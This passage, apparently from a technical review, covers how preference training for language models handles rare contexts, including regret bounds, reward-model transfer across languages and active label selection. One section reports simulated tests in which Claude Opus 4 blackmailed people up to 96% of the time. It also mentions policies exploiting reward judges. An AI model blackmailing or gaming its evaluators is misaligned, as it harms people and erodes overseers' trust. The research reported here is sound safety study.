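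With the KL penalty, small errors in the fitted rewards also cause little loss, because the loss in the penalised objective is at most 1/τ times an average of the squared errors. Squared errors shrink roughly as 1/t after t rounds, so their sum over T rounds grows roughly as log T. Wu and colleagues prove a regret of order exp(R/τ)·D·log T, where D measures the complexity of the reward class. Without a KL penalty, the usual rate is √T, which grows far faster.

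This argument depends on the size of exp(R/τ). Wu and colleagues set R/τ = 1 in their simulations, which makes it 2.7, and greedy sampling did almost as well as methods with a bonus. At R/τ = 10, as in the previous section's example, it is about 22,000. Ignoring other constants, 22,000 × log T is smaller than √T only after about 340 billion rounds.

The large factor corresponds to a real delay. Suppose R/τ = 10 and the reference policy gives a certain response once in 22,000 answers. If that response has reward R and all others have reward 0, the best penalised policy gives it half the time. A learner that draws two responses per round from policies that don't yet favour this response needs at least 11,000 rounds on average to see it. If the response is right only in a context that makes up 1 in 1,000 prompts, seeing it there takes 11 million rounds on average, unless labels from other contexts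 reveal its value first.

Wu and colleagues leave open whether the factor is necessary. Xie and colleagues' two-response problem suggests that some exponential dependence on 1/τ is unavoidable for greedy methods, because sampling from the reference policy doesn't help when it almost never produces the better response. The two results are compatible because greedy sampling is efficient when the penalty is strong, and a bonus becomes valuable when the penalty is weak enough to allow large changes.

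Real systems can be well into the second case. The summarisation models in *The Importance of Online Data* ended with KL divergences between 27 and 69 from their reference policies. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio above, so even 27 corresponds to a typical ratio of about 500 billion. This ratio overstates how new the summaries are, because many small changes of wording can add up to it over a whole summary. But a guarantee that multiplies regret by the largest possible ratio is useless when ratios are this large.

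### Borrowing from other reward models

A developer often has reward models from related tasks or other languages, none quite right for the new task. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, ask which to use for collecting data. Each model has a corresponding policy, and the most useful policy would already give the optimal policy's responses. They measure how close a policy π comes to this by averaging π*(a|x)/π(a|x) over the responses of the optimal policy π*. The average is 1 if the two policies are identical.

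Without a KL penalty, a policy can be nearly optimal and still be useless for finding the optimum. If one response has reward 1 and another 0.99, a policy that always gives the second loses only 0.01 but never tries the first. With a penalty, the candidate policies all keep some probability on every response the reference policy gives. Huang, Li and colleagues prove that the coverage ratio is then at most

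1 + K × (gap in the penalised objective)/τ,

where K is of order exp(2R/τ). A policy with a small enough gap must therefore cover the optimal policy well, so the learner can collect data with the best policy it has and explore at the same time.

The algorithm spends some rounds on ordinary online learning, for example with XPO. In the rest, it uses whichever candidate has the highest estimated value. One candidate is a policy trained with RPO on all the data so far, so the learner can correct for the errors of the borrowed models. Eventually, regret grows only as √T, with no factor for the number of possible responses.

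The constant K again weakens the guarantee. At R/τ = 1, a policy whose gap is a tenth of τ is guaranteed a coverage ratio of at most 1.9, but at R/τ = 10 the same guarantee requires a gap of about two billionths of τ.

The algorithm ranks borrowed models by their average value over all prompts, so it can pass over a model that does better in rare contexts. For example, a reward model trained on medical conversations may already score answers to overdose questions accurately. Suppose it loses nothing on those questions, which are 1 in 1,000 prompts, and 0.01 on everything else, while a general model loses 5 on overdose questions and nothing elsewhere. The average loss is about 0.01 for the medical model and 0.005 for the general model, so the algorithm would rank the general model higher. To benefit from the medical model, a developer would have to choose between models separately for each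 kind of prompt.

### A context that arrives once in 10,000 rounds

Regret weights losses by how often they occur, so it can stay small even when losses in a rare context are large, as can the average gap. An average gap of at most ε limits the gap at a context x only to ε/ρ(x). If a context makes up 1 in 10,000 prompts and a policy always incurs a loss of 1 there, the context adds T/10,000 to the regret after T rounds. A regret bound rules out this behaviour only once T/10,000 exceeds the bound. The table shows when that happens, with all other constants set to 1.

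| Regret bound | Rounds before it rules out a constant loss of 1 | Appearances of the context by then |
|---|---|---|
| √T | 100 million | 10,000 |
| exp(R/τ)·log T, with R/τ = 10 | 4.9 billion | 490,000 |
| d²/Δ, with d = 10 and Δ = 1 | 1 million | 100 |

An algorithm may learn much faster than its bound guarantees. APPO queries the rare context every time it appears until the width is small, so a few dozen appearances are enough in the two-feature example.

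Online DPO can be much slower, because a label is useful only if the two responses differ. In the milder version of the example, labels on common contexts lead to a fitted difference of −0.5 in the rare context, where the true difference is +1. With τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives both responses equally often, the learned policy gives the better response only 0.7% of the time. If it writes both responses when the rare context arrives, they differ in about 1 case in 75. If one response comes from the reference policy instead, as in XPO and in Wu and colleagues' algorithm, they differ half the time. Xie and colleagues also warn that drawing both responses from the current policy can prevent exploration even when the reference policy has good coverage.

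Defenders of taking contexts as they come can reply that a context seen once in 10,000 rounds hardly affects users' average experience either. A loss of 1 there adds only 0.0001 to the average loss per prompt. An improvement of 0.001 in every other context would change the average by about ten times as much, so a developer who has to choose between the two should label common prompts. Rare contexts do affect regret when there are many of them. In the earlier example with 200 rare contexts, the losses added up to a large average loss, so a learner would have to correct them to achieve low regret.

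The reply is sound if rewards measure everything that matters about a response. Bradley–Terry rewards don't, because they are fitted to how reliably people prefer one response to another. A reward difference of 1 means that people choose the better response 73% of the time. The worse response might be clumsily worded, or it might lead someone to delay calling an ambulance, and regret counts both as the same loss.

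## Does learning from common contexts carry over to rare ones?

The remedies so far assume that a developer learns what people want in a rare context mainly from labels. Other researchers point to pretraining as a much larger source of information, because the text used in it includes a great deal about overdoses, emergencies and bad advice. They argue that preference training mostly selects among behaviours the model already has. Labels on ordinary questions would train the model to act as a careful adviser, and it could then answer a question about an overdose as a careful adviser would, using what it learned in pretraining. If they are right, it matters little which contexts people label. That would fit a 2026 study in which random selection did as well as active selection.

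### How little preference training may have to add

LIMA, a 2023 paper, gave the idea its best-known form. It showed that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples could make a pretrained model strong at following instructions. It also proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and alignment only teaches it which format to use with users. Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving with far more than 1,000 fine-tuning examples.

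Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, attribute much of this dispute to undefined terms. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many hard tasks need only a short program once the program can use a pretrained model. The shortest program can't be computed, so they search for short ones, whose lengths are upper bounds on the complexity. These programs may contain compressed training examples, a small set of extra weights or a prompt.

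Some of these programs are tiny. Without adaptation, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3's score to 72.2%. Reaching a model's best performance can take a much larger program. SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, kept improving on the same problems until the program reached about 6 gigabytes.

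A label carries at most one bit, so a few thousand informative labels could in principle provide as much information as the short program. A small adaptation would also make the bound from the theory of active selection useful. That bound is d/√T for d directions and T labels. With 100,000 labels, it falls from about 13 to about 0.03 if preference training has to set only ten directions instead of 4,096.

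But a high score on a task is weak evidence that a model handles the task's rare inputs well. Vergara-Browne and colleagues average the score over all inputs, so failing every input of a type that makes up 0.1% of the total lowers the score by at most 0.1 percentage points. Their main tasks are maths, translation and instruction following, which test whether a model can do something, not whether it does what people prefer in an unusual situation.

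### How far labels reach

The uncertainty width turns the pretraining argument into a claim about angles. Suppose people have labelled 1,000 comparisons in common contexts, all with the feature difference (1, 0). With λ = 1, V has 1,001 and 1 on its diagonal. A comparison in a rare context has a feature difference of length 1 at an angle β to the common one. Its squared width was 1 before any labels and is now

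cos²β / 1,001 + sin²β.

The figures below are illustrative calculations and don't come from any of the papers. The last column gives the number of labels on the rare comparison itself that would have the same effect, since n such labels reduce the comparison's squared width to 1/(1 + n).

| Angle to the common direction | Squared width | Reduction | Equivalent labels on the rare comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
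| 10° | 0.03 | 97% | 31 |
| 30° | 0.25 | 75% | 3 |
| 60° | 0.75 | 25% | 1/3 |
| 90° | 1 | 0% | 0 |

At 60°, a thousand labels from common contexts are less informative than one label from the rare context. Collecting more common labels hardly helps, because the sin²β term doesn't shrink. Even at 10°, going from 1,000 common labels to 10,000 lowers the squared width only from 0.031 to 0.030. When the labelled comparisons point in many directions, the relevant angle is between the rare comparison and the closest combination of labelled ones.

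If the estimation error B is 2, as in the earlier example, the fitted reward difference is off by at most 0.35 at 10° and 1.7 at 60°. For a true difference of 1, the common labels are therefore enough to determine which response is better at 10° but not at 60°. The width is the same at 120° as at 60°, although at 120° the common labels lead to the wrong choice, as in the two-feature example.

The pretraining argument holds only if most rare comparisons lie at small angles to common ones. Two random directions among 4,096 features are typically about 89° apart, so pretraining has to arrange the features such that, for instance, "puts the user in danger" points in the same direction in a question about wiring as in a question about pills.

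A small width also helps only if the features are right. They may leave out what sets the rare context apart, or they may represent its two responses almost identically. In the second case, z is close to zero. With λ = 1, the width can't exceed the length of z, so it is small before anyone has labelled anything, and the reward model appears certain only because its features barely distinguish the responses.

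Liu (2025), in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, suggests that the angles might be large because reward models process rare cases in specialised groups of neurons, called circuits, which get little training signal. Liu states a bound in which the error on rare cases exceeds the error on common ones by two terms, one that falls as 1/√N, where N is the number of rare training examples, and one that grows with the difference between the circuits for rare and common cases. The paper contains no proof of the bound and no experiments, and the findings it builds on concern rare words in language models. Researchers could test the hypothesis by altering the activity of a suspected circuit and measuring how the rewards change.

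### Reward models in other languages

Language is the best-studied case of transfer because translating a comparison changes the context but keeps the content. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) gave early evidence, from summarisation and open-ended dialogue, that a reward model trained in one language can help align a language model in another.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran a more demanding test in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*. They machine-translated 86,000 English comparisons into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained a separate reward model on each version, including the original English. They did this for two 3-billion-parameter base models, then measured accuracy on translated copies of RewardBench, a collection of comparisons with known better answers. In all eight pairings of base model and language, the reward model trained on English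 was more accurate than the one trained on the test language, by 2.6 to 6.0 percentage points.

A tie would have been enough to support the pretraining argument, since it would already have made the target-language labels unnecessary. But the models trained on the test languages learned from machine translations, and translation errors may account for part of their deficit. On ordinary chat in Chinese, the reward model trained on English was 14.0 points worse with one base model and 11.1 points worse with the other, but large gains on reasoning problems outweighed this loss in the averages.

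Hong and colleagues think English works well because training on it disturbs the pretrained features least. They gave each reward model the same passages in five languages and measured how far its internal representations had collapsed onto a single direction. The models trained on English stayed closest to the original, while those trained on Korean tended to collapse most. If they are right, labels in the target language can damage the features that make transfer possible.

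Transfer looks weaker in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), which used preferences from three Reddit forums. Reward models trained on the English originals chose the preferred response in 57% to 68% of comparisons translated into Korean, Thai and Chinese, compared with 51% to 60% for the base model without this training. Forum users disagree about what makes a good answer, which limits how accurate any reward model can be, so these modest figures don't necessarily mean that transfer failed.

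The clearest failures come from languages with little text of any kind. In *RELIC*, Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025) translated three preference datasets into several Indian languages and corrected the translations by hand. They then tested two open reward models that do well in Hindi. In Bodo, Santali and Manipuri, the models' accuracies ranged from 44% to 61% and averaged 52%, hardly better than guessing. For example, when a user asked how to hotwire a car, the reward model scored the safe response higher in English and Hindi, but in Bodo it scored the unsafe response higher (−2.45 versus −3.64).

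The reward model's weak grasp of Santali is a likely cause. A plot of its last hidden layer shows safe and unsafe Santali responses mixed together, which is the case where z carries no useful information. If the model can't read Santali properly, more English comparisons won't help, and a modest number of Santali comparisons may not either.

The remedy that Ghosal and colleagues propose provides some evidence that learning does carry over. They put examples from related, better-resourced languages into the reward model's prompt, and trained a retriever to pick examples that bring out the contrast between good and bad responses. Average accuracy over the same three languages rose from 52% to 64% without any change to the reward model's weights, so some of the relevant knowledge was already in the model. But the retriever was trained on labelled responses in the target language, so the method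 still needs some of these labels.

Newer models have narrowed the gap in many languages. *CroCo* (2026) reports that a recent open reward model with 8 billion parameters beats the original baselines on multilingual RewardBench. In *Lost in Translation*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models as judges of answers about images. They used the 23 languages of multilingual RewardBench and added Bengali and Kazakh because they considered none of the 23 low-resource. GPT-5 picked the better answer 81.7% of the time in English and 80.6% in Kazakh.

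If a judge is weak even in English, its low scores in other languages may not show a failure of transfer. Laskar and colleagues say that Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite collapses to an average of 40.8%, but it scored only 40.2% in English, so language can't explain its result. They also counted an answer as wrong if their script couldn't read the judge's output, which can push a score below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. GPT-5's result shows that a model can judge well in Kazakh, but not that it learned to do so from labels in other languages, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how many Kazakh comparisons it used.

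Training results show the same divide. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) studied nine base models trained by reinforcement learning to reason in various languages. For lower-resource languages such as Swahili and Telugu, training in the language itself helped more, and transfer from other languages helped less. English was often not the best language to transfer from. For example, in two of the models, training in Bengali transferred best to Chinese. The study tested reasoning, not learning from human comparisons, so it applies to preferences only by analogy.

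### What accuracy on translated pairs leaves out

A reward model can rank responses correctly within each language and still score the languages on different scales. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested four trained reward models and four prompted judges on the same content in 23 languages. Accuracy on pairs was often above 90%, but languages with less training text tended to get higher scores. With the same passing threshold for every language, pass rates differed by up to 43 percentage points.

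Such shifts cancel out when a policy compares responses to one prompt in one language, but they do harm when a developer filters responses by absolute score. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the reward model scored a poor answer to a loaded question about free speech at −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so the filter rejected only the English version. A policy might also learn to raise its reward by switching languages, although Zhou and colleagues didn't train one to check.

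They found that evaluators tended to give higher scores where they were less certain, which is the opposite of pessimism. A policy trained on such rewards would shift towards responses for which the reward model's estimates are least certain.

Translated benchmarks also assume that the better answer in English is the better answer everywhere. This is reasonable for a maths problem or a request for help hotwiring a car, but less so for tone, politeness or local advice. For *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) collected 6,423 human-annotated pairs in 47 language varieties to measure whether responses match the quality of a native speaker's. Without further training, language models judged these pairs less well than human annotators did. Fine-tuning improved the models substantially, but their judgments still differed from the humans'. Labels from the context itself evidently helped,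 even for models that had already learned a good deal about judging responses.

### Preferences that change with the prompt

Two people can ask the same question and want different answers. If one reward function is used for everyone, the policy will give some people answers they don't want, however many labels are collected. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) removes this ambiguity by stating the preference in the prompt, so the only remaining question is whether reward models take it into account.

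Their benchmark has 1,097 instances. For each one, language models wrote four responses in different styles to the same request, then four prompts that each make one of the responses the right choice. For a request to define armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, so the short, formal response fits best. Another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop, so the long, casual one does. Each prompt also has two rewordings.

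Of the 24 reward models and judges that Zhou and Li tested, the best chose correctly between two responses 70% of the time. When the choice was among all four responses, the best result was 49%, compared with 25% for guessing. Changing the wording of the prompt often changed the verdict. The reward model with the highest pairwise accuracy ranked the four responses in the same order for all three wordings in only 58% of cases.

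In the linear model, these cases need features that combine the prompt with the response, because formality should raise a response's score on the first prompt and lower it on the second. If a reward model has no such features and learns from common prompts that people usually like formal answers, it will also reward formality on the workshop prompt, where it should penalise it.

Model size doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. A judge with 235 billion parameters scored 69.8% on pairs, about the same as the best reward model, which has 8 billion. The training method may matter more. An explicit reward model scored 62.7%, while a DPO-trained model built on the same base scored 55.4% when used as a judge.

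RMGAP is still indirect evidence about rare contexts. Zhou and Li didn't vary how many similar prompts the reward models had seen in training, so they can't tell whether seeing too few caused the errors. Language models wrote all the responses and prompts, and the correct choice is whichever response a prompt was written to favour. The researchers checked a fifth of the instances by hand, but real users might care less about these differences in style.

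### Long conversations and work with tools

A context includes the conversation so far, so a question about suicide in the first message is a different context from the same question after two hundred messages. Comparisons on short chats may provide little information about the longer conversation. In an August 2025 blog post quoted in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, OpenAI acknowledged a weakness of this kind, writing that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards.

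Thin coverage is one possible cause. Another is a failure of capability, since a model can lose track of what someone wrote a hundred messages earlier. The passage doesn't distinguish between the two. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes later updates that help the model notice subtle signs of risk as they build up over time in conversations.

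Models that work alone for long periods raise a related problem. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a model built for such work had shown unwanted behaviour in limited internal use that the company's existing evaluations had missed. The company paused access, wrote new evaluations based on what it had seen, and strengthened the model and its safeguards before restoring access. This shows that the tests covered the new contexts badly, but the account is less clear about whether the training data did too.

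Anthropic's tests of agentic misalignment place a model in a simulated setting where it has tools and an opportunity to do harm, such as by blackmailing someone. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* considers two possible causes of the harmful behaviour these tests found. Post-training may have accidentally rewarded it, or it may have come from the pretrained model, with post-training doing too little to discourage it. Anthropic now thinks the second cause is largely responsible. When it trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its alignment data was ordinary chat-based RLHF data without tool use. That had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but it wasn't enough for agents.

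A fuller version on Anthropic's alignment blog describes the model as reverting to its "pretraining prior". The linear model predicts the same thing, since a regularised fit gives no weight to a direction without labels, and the KL penalty then keeps the policy where the reference policy was. This is a problem for the pretraining argument, because a pretrained model was trained on text about blackmailers as well as careful advisers. Without labels that carry over to the new context, nothing ensures that it will imitate the advisers.

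Anthropic's next step supports a weaker form of the argument. One of the training sets it settled on is deliberately different from the tests. In it, a user faces an ethically ambiguous situation and could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking norms or evading oversight. According to *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, while Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. Training on ordinary chats didn't carry over to the test, but training on conversations about ethical dilemmas seems to have carried over at least in part. These conversations may lie at a much smaller angle to the test than ordinary chats do. Since Anthropic changed several things at once, the scores don't show how much this training set contributed.

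The content of the responses mattered as well as the choice of contexts. Claw Times, a secondary source, reports an Anthropic experiment on a smaller model. Training on well-behaved responses to prompts that closely matched the test lowered the blackmail rate only from 22% to 15%. When Anthropic rewrote the responses to include reasoning about values and ethics, the rate fell to 3%. Labelling or demonstrating the right choice in a rare context may therefore achieve little if the example leaves out the feature that made the choice right.

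A later study on Anthropic's alignment blog reports substantial progress on the original blackmail tests but finds concerning behaviour in other simulated deployments. The researchers found these cases by thinking up situations in which a failure would plausibly do harm and running models through simulations of them. ReQueST automates a similar search for informative contexts.

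## Does active selection beat random sampling in practice?

If pretraining already supplies most of what a policy needs, choosing carefully what to label should gain little over random sampling. Experiments on language models conflict. Das et al., Mehta et al. and Lin et al. each report that their method beat random sampling. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) tested an older active method on newer models and found no consistent advantage. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) compared nine rules for choosing which two responses to label. Some did much better than random selection, and others did worse.

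The experiments differ in what they select and how they measure success. In nearly all of them, a classifier, a reward model or a language model provided the labels instead of people. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the policy's response after preference training to its response before.

| Experiment | What the rule selects | Policy models | Judge | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
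| Das and colleagues, film reviews | Prompts, each with a fixed pair of responses | GPT-2 | Sentiment classifier | Reward accuracy, win rate |
| Das and colleagues, dialogue | Prompts, each with a fixed pair of responses | Gemma-2B | 7B reward model | Reward accuracy, win rate |
| Mehta and colleagues | Prompts and responses | GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B, Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | Win rate |
| Lin and colleagues | Prompts and responses | Gemma-2B, Qwen3-4B, Llama-2-7B | The reward model that gave the labels | Average reward on 100 prompts |
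| Oh and colleagues | Prompts and responses | Four models, 1.7B to 7B | Three reward models and the GPT-5 family | Win rate, seven benchmarks |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Responses only | Tulu 3 8B | Public benchmarks | Average of four benchmarks, reward accuracy |

### Experiments in which active selection won

The largest reported reduction in preference data comes from the experiment on IMDb film reviews. Das and colleagues trained GPT-2 to complete reviews, built 10,000 pairs of completions and had a sentiment classifier mark the more positive one as better. A reward model trained on 5% of the data, chosen by APO, was much more accurate on 2,000 held-out pairs than one trained on a random 40%. They then trained policies on a 10% APO sample and on the random 40%. The APO policy beat the starting model 72% of the time and the random policy 54%. The language-model version of AE-Borda reached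 62%.

A saving this large is surprising for such a simple task. Only sentiment matters, so random pairs should soon cover the relevant direction in feature space. If random sampling is still far behind with eight times as many labels, the cause may be a poorly trained reward model rather than a lack of information. The dialogue experiment gives some support for this, because accuracy there rose when the reward model was trained for more passes over the same labels.

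For the dialogue experiment, Das and colleagues took single-turn conversations from Anthropic-HH, a dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. They sorted the pairs by the difference in reward that a 7B reward model gave the two responses, then built a training pool of 8,000:

- 4,500 pairs with a difference between −1 and 1;
- 2,500 with a difference between 1 and 3;
- 1,000 with a difference above 3.

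APO's reward model was more accurate than random sampling's on 2,000 test pairs from outside this pool. The APO policy won 55% of comparisons with the starting model, while the random-sampling policy won 40%, so training on randomly sampled pairs appears to have made the model worse. Das and colleagues say they chose this mix to highlight the importance of careful selection. The result therefore shows that APO works on a pool where most pairs are nearly tied, but not how much it would help on an ordinary one. APO's uncertainty width doesn't depend on reward differences, so APO probably avoids nearly tied pairs indirectly. Responses of similar quality often have similar features, which makes z short and the width small.

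Mehta and colleagues ran experiments on eight pairings of model and dataset. GPT-4o-mini gave the labels, and GPT-4o judged the final responses twice, with the order reversed the second time. Active selection beat uniform sampling, mainly later in training, and they report improvements of over 13% in the best cases. They describe the results as noisy, since they could run each experiment only a few times.

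One of the datasets Mehta and colleagues used has 217,000 questions from the quiz show Jeopardy!. It ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. A model can learn little about the answers to some trivia questions from labels on others, so they measured whether the policy learned to abstain when its answer would have been wrong. Policies trained with active selection did so more often than those trained with random sampling, but both rarely abstained.

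Lin and colleagues compared four selection methods more directly, giving each the same budget of 50 labels per round. ActiveDPO generally earned the highest average reward across three models and two datasets, one of summaries and one of long answers. With Llama-2-7B on summaries, the other methods had caught up by the last round.

APO did not consistently beat random sampling in these tests, so its advantage on film reviews may not carry over to other tasks. But the comparison put APO at a disadvantage, because Lin and colleagues kept its responses fixed, as in its original design, while ActiveDPO generated new ones as the policy improved. Some of ActiveDPO's lead may come from these newer responses. Lin and colleagues also note that selection methods tend to differ less in performance on larger models and on very noisy datasets.

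Zhao and Jun report that their two algorithms consistently outperformed existing methods on real and synthetic data, both in reward accuracy and in best-of-N sampling, where a model generates N responses and returns the one with the highest fitted reward. They leave open how a more accurate reward model affects the policy trained on it. Melo and colleagues published an earlier method in 2024 that combines the reward model's uncertainty with an entropy term that favours varied prompts. Das and colleagues note that this method has no theoretical guarantee.

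All of these favourable results come from researchers testing their own methods. Designers usually know how to tune their new method and may spend less effort on the baseline, though that doesn't make the results wrong.

### The experiment that found no advantage

Oh and colleagues tested Active Preference Learning (APL), a rule based on work that Muldrew and colleagues published in 2024. It works in two stages:

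1. The current policy writes several responses to each candidate prompt. APL keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, estimated as the average of −log π(a|x) over those responses.
2. Among pairs of responses to these prompts, APL picks those with the largest difference in DPO's implicit reward.

Four models were trained with online DPO, using 10,000 examples for each of three tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. In every experiment, the judge that gave the labels also measured the win rate.

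Random sampling had a higher average win rate than APL in 17 of 27 combinations of model, task and judge, with three runs of each method. With judges from the GPT-5 family, it was ahead in all six combinations, by 3 to 19 percentage points. On general instructions, Qwen2.5-7B trained with APL won only 49% to 52% of comparisons with its starting model under these judges, so APL had hardly improved it. When trained with random sampling, it won 53% to 58%.

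These results are evidence against APL, but much weaker evidence against rules based on the uncertainty width. Entropy measures how varied the policy's responses are, not uncertainty about people's preferences. A request for a poem has high entropy because many different poems would be suitable. The formula also sums over the whole response, so it favours prompts that get long answers.

The second stage of APL has a more serious problem, because it favours pairs for which the model predicts a large difference. Early in training the model is often wrong about these pairs, so labelling them helps, but later it is usually right about them and learns little from their labels. Lin and colleagues give this explanation for why APL did worse than random sampling on Llama-2-7B. In the milder two-feature example, the fitted difference after 100 common labels is 1 in common contexts and −0.5 in the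 rare one. The second stage would therefore keep choosing common contexts, although the model is wrong only in the rare one.

Oh and colleagues attribute random sampling's success to strong pretraining and to the variety of responses the current policy already produces. Their experiments don't rule out a weak selection rule as the explanation. They acknowledge that they tested only one active method and no model above 7 billion parameters.

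APL may make training more stable, but the evidence is weak. The average benchmark score fell by more than 9 points in six pairings with random sampling and in three with APL. On harmlessness, random sampling lowered Gemma-2B's average score by about 10 points with one judge and 12 with another, while APL left it almost unchanged. The random runs varied so much, however, that a collapse in one run out of three could explain most of the loss. On general instructions, some pairings collapsed under both methods and one collapsed only under APL.

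The collapses also show that a win rate can mislead. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with one reward model as judge, its responses shrank from an average of 206 characters until, by step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%. Both Das and colleagues and Lin and colleagues also judged policies with the kind of automatic score they used in training, and a policy can exploit errors in such a score.

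APL was also slow. One cycle of selecting, labelling and training took 181 seconds, 20.2 times as long as the 9 seconds for random sampling. How much this matters depends on the price of a label. If a GPU cost $4 an hour, the extra 172 seconds would cost 19 cents. That is poor value when a model provides labels cheaply, but a doctor's judgement on one overdose question would cost far more than 19 cents.

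### Near-ties or large quality gaps?

Melikidze and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and varied only the rule for choosing which two responses to compare. Thirty open models from 12 families responded to each of about 60,000 prompts, and each rule selected two of the responses. A language model scored both for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the one with the higher average score was labeled as preferred. The researchers then trained one policy with DPO and one reward model on each resulting dataset. The table gives the improvement over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1.

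| Rule | Pair it looks for | Four policy benchmarks | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that might be best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | One that might be best and one that might be worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |

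Melikidze and colleagues count a difference as significant if it is at least 0.008 on the policy benchmarks or 0.02 in reward accuracy. By that standard, InfoMax was worse than random selection for training a policy and about as good for training a reward model. Their own methods, DRTS and DeltaUCB, were better than random selection for both. With 5,000 to 10,000 labelled pairs, these two methods produced better policies than random selection did with 60,000.

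More than half of DRTS's lead on the four policy benchmarks comes from AlpacaEval 2, which uses automatic preference judgements. The lead also depends on the training method. When the dataset was large, random selection did much better with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, than with DPO itself.

These findings seem to contradict Zhao and Jun, who argue that near-ties are the most informative comparisons, but the two groups have different aims. Zhao and Jun want to predict the better response in every pair, so they have no reason to label a pair again once its winner is clear. Melikidze and colleagues want the policy to write better responses, and even a correct label on two almost equally good answers can't help much with that.

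The best gap between two responses depends on the aim, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the responses differ along a single feature whose true weight is 1, and the better response is ahead by s, so z has length s. One label adds s²p(1 − p) to the more exact version of V, where p is the chance that the better response wins. This term measures how much information the label gives about the weight. Suppose instead that each label moves a small amount of the policy's probability, δ, from the losing response to the winning one. The expected reward then rises by δ × s(2p − 1), which allows for labels that favour the worse response.

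| Reward difference, s | Chance the better response wins | Information about the weight | Expected gain in reward, divided by δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.17 | 4.9 |

Information peaks at a difference of about 2.4, while the policy's expected gain keeps rising as the difference grows. Near-ties between similar responses therefore contribute little to either. This would explain why rules that select pairs with large gaps can also produce good reward models, as long as the gaps are not so large that every label is predictable.

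However, responses can also be nearly tied because their strengths cancel. One answer to an overdose question may be more complete while the other urges the user more firmly to get help. Their rewards can be almost equal even though z is long, and we can learn a lot from a label about how people weigh the two qualities. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule favours these ties over ties between similar responses because its confidence intervals are wider when z is longer.

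InfoMax has a different bias because it measures uncertainty as a range of probabilities. If the fitted reward difference is 0 and may be wrong by 1 in either direction, the chance that the first response wins is between 27% and 73%. If the fitted difference is 3, with the same possible error, the chance is between 88% and 98%. InfoMax therefore selects the tied pair, although both reward differences are equally uncertain.

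DeltaUCB avoids APL's mistake with confident predictions because it adds a margin for uncertainty to the predicted gap. A similar rule could be used to choose contexts in the two-feature example. With a margin of twice the uncertainty width, the largest plausible gap after 100 common labels would be about 1.2 in common contexts and 2.2 in the rare one, so the rule would choose the rare context. But Melikidze and colleagues used DeltaUCB only to choose between responses to a given prompt, and left prompt selection to future work.

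### More prompts or more responses per prompt?

A developer with a fixed budget can label many prompts once or a few prompts several times. None of these experiments compares the two using the same number of labels, but Melikidze and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that scoring more responses per prompt is no substitute for choosing a useful pair. One of their baselines, MaxMin, has the judge score all 30 responses to every prompt and keeps the best and the worst. It improved the policy benchmarks by 0.111, slightly less than DRTS, which needs scores for only two responses. Another baseline scores four random responses and pairs the best with one of the others. It improved the benchmarks by 0.036, less than selecting two responses at random.

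The number of responses to a prompt also limits how many feature directions their comparisons can cover. With m responses, the limit is m − 1, however many pairs people compare. For example, three responses form three pairs, but the feature difference between the first and third is the sum of the other two differences. More labels on the same prompt can reduce noise, but they can't cover a direction that appears only in other contexts.

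For rare contexts, this favours labelling more prompts over collecting more labels per prompt. Suppose a kind of question makes up 1 in 1,000 prompts and shares no features with the rest. With 1,000 labels on different random prompts, the chance that at least one covers this kind of question is 63%. With ten labels on each of 100 random prompts, the chance is only 10%, although ten labels would settle a single comparison much more reliably than one.

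The large reduction in labels reported for DRTS and DeltaUCB may therefore leave rare kinds of questions out of the dataset. Each label in that experiment uses a new prompt, so cutting the dataset from 60,000 labels to 10,000 also removes 50,000 prompts. If a kind of question makes up 1 in 10,000 prompts, the chance of missing it rises from 0.2% to 37%. A policy trained on the smaller dataset can be better on average even if the dataset contains no questions of that kind.

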